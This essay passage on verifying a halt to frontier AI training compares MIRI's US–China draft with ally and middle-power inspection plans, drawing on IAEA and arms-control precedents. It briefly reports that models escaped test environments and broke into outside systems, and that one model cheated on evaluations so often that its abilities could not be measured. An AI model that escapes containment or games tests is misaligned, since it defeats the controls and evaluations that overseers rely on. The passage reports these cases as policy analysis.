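An ally of the United States that joined MIRI's agreement would be inspected far more than it inspected others. Under the draft, any training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors who are on site. A French company would therefore need permission from both superpowers, while France would have no say over a run in Texas. The agreement's technical body must also pass everything it learns, unfiltered, to Washington and Beijing, but the IAEA is allowed to tell governments almost nothing about what it sees in European plants.

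The draft lets any member request a challenge inspection of a suspected secret site. If the executive council approves, the suspected state must open the site within 24 hours, and in the meantime officials from other members may search vehicles that leave. Both the inspected state and the requesting state must accept the inspectors. No member has to allow more than 20 challenge inspections a year.

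The weak point is the council, which at first consists of the United States and China and decides by consensus, so either could veto an inspection of its own territory. Scher and colleagues cite the Chemical Weapons Convention as their model, but under that convention a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's council votes to stop it. A finding that a country had broken the agreement would apparently also require consensus. If Denmark suspected an American site, it could file a complaint and receive an explanation within five days, but the United States could then use its veto.

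The draft makes up for this by relying on the two leading states, the United States and China, to watch each other. Each would use its own intelligence services, and a state with credible evidence of a violation could act without waiting for a verdict, in an emergency even by sabotage or an air strike. That might deter the two from cheating each other, but it is little use to a small ally, which could hardly make a credible threat to attack the United States.

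The draft is stricter on military computing than the Euratom Treaty, which exempts defence material altogether. Scher and colleagues concede that armed forces and intelligence agencies may not want any monitoring. They would still keep military and intelligence data centres inside the agreement, but let sensitive ones rely more on automatic equipment and less on foreign inspectors. Much of that equipment does not exist yet, and the draft would require operators to switch off any chips that inspectors cannot verify, which the Pentagon seems very unlikely to do.

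### The case for starting with rivals

Scher and colleagues start with China because they think a halt without it would be short. By their estimate, if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused and nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next country would probably catch up within a couple of years. Scher and Thiergart started from a similar premise in earlier work from the same institute, and they suggest reading their survey of verification methods as an answer to how the United States and China could check each other.

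MIRI's *The Coalition* uses wartime examples, such as the Western Allies and the Soviet Union fighting the Axis together, to answer the objection that rivals will not cooperate. The argument depends on leaders seeing advanced AI as a threat on the scale of the Axis, and few seem to. But according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), fears of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for Trump and Xi's next meeting.

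Even the plans that start with rivals build up to inspection gradually. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) suggests that the two countries first promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure. They would then warn each other of large training runs, and only after that negotiate limits and test ways of verifying them. Other countries would join last. Daley's *Proving the Negative* (2026) considers a smaller bargain, in which both sides keep developing AI but declare their largest training runs to a jointly governed secretariat. Daley adds that a country expecting a lasting advantage from its lead would have no reason to accept even this.

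### The case for starting with allies

Belfield gives three reasons why China would probably stay out of an international agency: general hostility between China and the United States, Chinese anger at American controls on chip exports, and fear of Chinese spying. An agency of American allies would avoid all three. It would also include the countries that make advanced chips, so it could reward members with access to those chips. Chips go out of date within a few years, so a state that lost access would soon fall behind.

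The middle-power plan is attractive for a different reason, since its members need not wait for Washington. The idea of such a coalition already has political backing, though not for inspecting data centres. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, called on middle powers to work together in a speech at Davos in January 2026. Emerson (2026) argues in *A ‘Middle Power Coalition’ and Why This Has Become a Global Necessity* that the EU would have to play a major part.

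But the plan's entry threshold would require a coalition that extends well beyond allies. The EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia easily exceed 20 per cent of the world's output but have only about 9 per cent of its people, so those allies would need India, or several countries the size of Brazil and Indonesia, to join them. The United States could also press members one at a time to leave, and most of those allies depend on it for their defence.

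Some people want the same countries to build frontier models rather than halt. In *Access is Not Safety*, Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey propose that mid-sized economies pool their chips, power and researchers to do so. They are encouraged by progress in distributed training, which could link the countries' data centres across borders. MIRI's draft would restrict research on distributed training because it could be used to hide a training run.

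### When one member owns most of the chips

Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey estimate that the United States has about ten times as much AI compute in operation as Europe, and they expect a large gap to remain through 2030. In a coalition of the two, the United States would own about 91 per cent of the compute subject to inspection. Using an older dataset, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues found in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) that about 75 per cent of the computing power in their sample was in the United States and 15 per cent was in China. If every country except China joined, the American share of the coalition's total would be about 88 per cent. The sample covered only part of the world's AI compute, and neither source is precise enough to rank Britain, Japan and Canada.

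With holdings this unequal, the degree to which inspection is mutual depends on the size of training run the coalition bans. If it banned only runs the size of Grok 4's or larger, few members besides the United States could break the rule within a useful time, so most inspections would involve foreigners visiting American sites. Under MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, 1,000 H100s could complete a forbidden run in a month. At the prices MIRI used, those chips would cost about $31 million, which any European government could afford. Every member could then plausibly cheat, and the United States would have its own reason to want inspectors in Europe.

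A low limit therefore makes inspection more reciprocal but much harder. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find a data centre with 10,000 H100s, are unsure about one with 1,000, and think clusters below 100 may be quite difficult to find. Equal inspection rights would also affect members differently. If the United States had ten times as many suspicious buildings as another member, the draft's annual cap of 20 challenge inspections would expose a tenth as large a share of its suspicious buildings.

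The allies could offset some of this by opening their factories. Taiwan makes most advanced chips, using machines from the Netherlands and memory largely from South Korea. MIRI's draft would put inspectors in such plants to track every new AI chip. In a halt coalition, American inspectors might watch production in Taiwan and the Netherlands while Dutch inspectors visited data centres in Virginia. Each side would then give up something valuable, which is closer to the balance between Argentina and Brazil than an exchange of data-centre visits would be. Taiwan's diplomatic position need not prevent this, because Taiwan already admits IAEA inspectors under an arrangement with the United States, which Scher and colleagues suggest copying.

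Belfield points out that these suppliers also have leverage. If the United States insisted on building advanced AI alone, its allies could in theory withhold chips, machines and electricity and start a project without it. They could make the same threat to obtain inspection rights. Belfield doubts they would carry out the threat, because the East Asian suppliers rely on the United States for protection against China.

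### What governments and companies have done so far

American companies have proposed more outside access than they have given. In November 2026, Amodei outlined a law that would place evaluators inside frontier laboratories, let the government block risky training, and make companies wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He proposed this to the US Congress, and it would not give allied governments their own inspectors. Anthropic itself has taken two narrower steps, neither of which gives outsiders access. It delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, and said it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

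The proposal had critics on both sides. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, and David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had objected in September to letting the industry police itself, noting that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. If Americans cannot agree to admit American evaluators, a treaty that admits inspectors from allies such as Belgium is far from being accepted.

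The EU has come closest to demanding access from an ally's companies. Since August 2026 its AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale in Europe and fine their makers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month. Both companies had disclosed that models escaped from test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. Some lawyers think the Commission has no authority over such tests because of the Act's exemption for research.

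These powers would help a halt coalition only a little. They cover companies that want to sell in Europe, and a state breaking a halt would not put its secret model on sale. The Act also exempts AI used only for military or national security purposes.

The US government's most relevant act was to withdraw foreign access to an AI model. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey recount that on 2 June 2026 Anthropic gave the EU's cybersecurity agency, NATO and other European bodies access to Claude Mythos 5, a model with unusual hacking ability. Ten days later the US Department of Commerce ordered the company to cut off every foreign national. The department lifted the order on 1 July.

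Scher and colleagues mention that American export law already treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, for which a company needs a licence. That includes inspectors from allied countries. An administration that had tired of a halt could therefore keep European inspectors out of a laboratory by refusing licences, without leaving the treaty. To prevent this, each coalition member would need to exempt inspectors from such rules in its own law before the first visit.

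| Step | Status in December 2026 | Effect on foreign access |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators inside laboratories | Proposal to the US Congress | None |
| Anthropic's delay and waiting period | Voluntary commitments by one company | None |
| EU power to evaluate models | Law in force | Covers models offered in Europe |
| EU investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI | Reported plan | Unknown |
| American order on Mythos | Binding, lifted after 19 days | Removed it |

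Access to a model is also less useful to inspectors than it sounds. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in June that one OpenAI model cheated so often in tests that METR could not measure its abilities reliably. Inspectors enforcing a compute limit would at least avoid this problem, because they would be measuring chips instead of a model's abilities.

### Why allies might agree sooner

Only a few allies would need to sign an agreement to control the chips. Belfield notes that many steps in making them involve only one to three companies, all in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. By comparison, each of the goods that nuclear suppliers control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

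Some of the necessary contacts also exist already. In 2024 the EU and ten countries, including Canada and Singapore, agreed to link their AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test frontier models. The British and American institutes planned to exchange staff and test at least one model together. Exchanged staff, unlike inspectors, cannot search anything, but officials who have arranged for a British scientist to handle an American company's model have dealt with some of the questions about clearances and secrets that an inspection treaty would raise.

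Rivals struggle to agree even on the number of inspections. Daley recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three a year to check a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Both figures reflected how much doubt each government would accept and how much spying it feared, rather than a technical calculation. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests, which were the ones that needed inspectors. Allies who fear each other's spies less should find it easier to agree on a number. They could also begin with inspectors on site, while rivals might have to wait for equipment that both trusted.

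Resident inspectors would be less unusual for American companies than the companies might claim. The US government already keeps two in each commercial nuclear power plant, and slaughterhouses cannot operate without federal inspectors present. The difference would be that these inspectors come from other countries.

Allies might agree on inspection rules in a year and still refuse to halt because China had not halted. If the six-month estimate is about right, an American government that joined a halt without China would soon have to explain at home why it was giving away its lead. Allies could still draft the rules, train inspectors and practise at volunteer sites before any halt began, which would save time later, whoever joined.

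### Why allies might settle for less

The plan written for allies is the least intrusive of the four. The agency Belfield proposes would begin by testing models, then link national institutes, agree on standards and monitor compliance remotely. It would try out data-centre inspections only in its fifth and last phase, and even then inspectors might only open randomly chosen racks to check for tampering with the monitoring. The IAEA took thirteen years to agree on its standard inspection rules, as Belfield observes, and large language models have not existed that long. MIRI's draft, written for rivals, gives states 120 days to register their chips and relies on inspectors at the sites from the start.

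The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Belfield wants development to continue, while Scher and colleagues believe it could kill everyone. People who fear extinction would presumably want strict inspection of allies too. But the difference also reflects what each group thinks it must prove. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), which adopts the same US–China framework, assumes that countries will not trust one another to enforce an agreement on themselves. Allies are more likely to trust each other in this way, and a government that trusts its partner has less reason to push for access to its data centres.

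Domestic politics has the same effect. Daley warns that opponents of a deal with a rival can use any remaining doubt to demand more proof. If an American president signed a halt with China, senators would ask how anyone could know that China was complying. Few would ask that about Canada, so the president would face little pressure to insist on better access there.

Companies would press for less inspection. In the 1990s American drug makers lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared for their trade secrets, and AI companies have secrets at least as valuable. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, reviewed 24 of the IAEA's methods and discussed three in detail. Krawec rated the feasibility of a shared database of public information as high, voluntary reports from companies as moderate, and a full inventory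 of the hardware in each data centre as low, because the inventory would need a central body with the power to compel it. Allies who wanted quick results would probably start with the database and the voluntary reports, but a competent cheat could evade both.

An inspection system can start small and grow. The IAEA's first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors. The agency now carries out about 3,000 checks a year across more than 1,300 facilities, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues. But governments had to negotiate each expansion, and sometimes agreed only after a scandal such as Iraq's secret programme. A halt coalition could instead set dates in the original treaty for the first inventory, the first routine visit and the first unannounced visit. A reluctant member would then have to win a vote to stop the inspections and could not simply delay their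 start.
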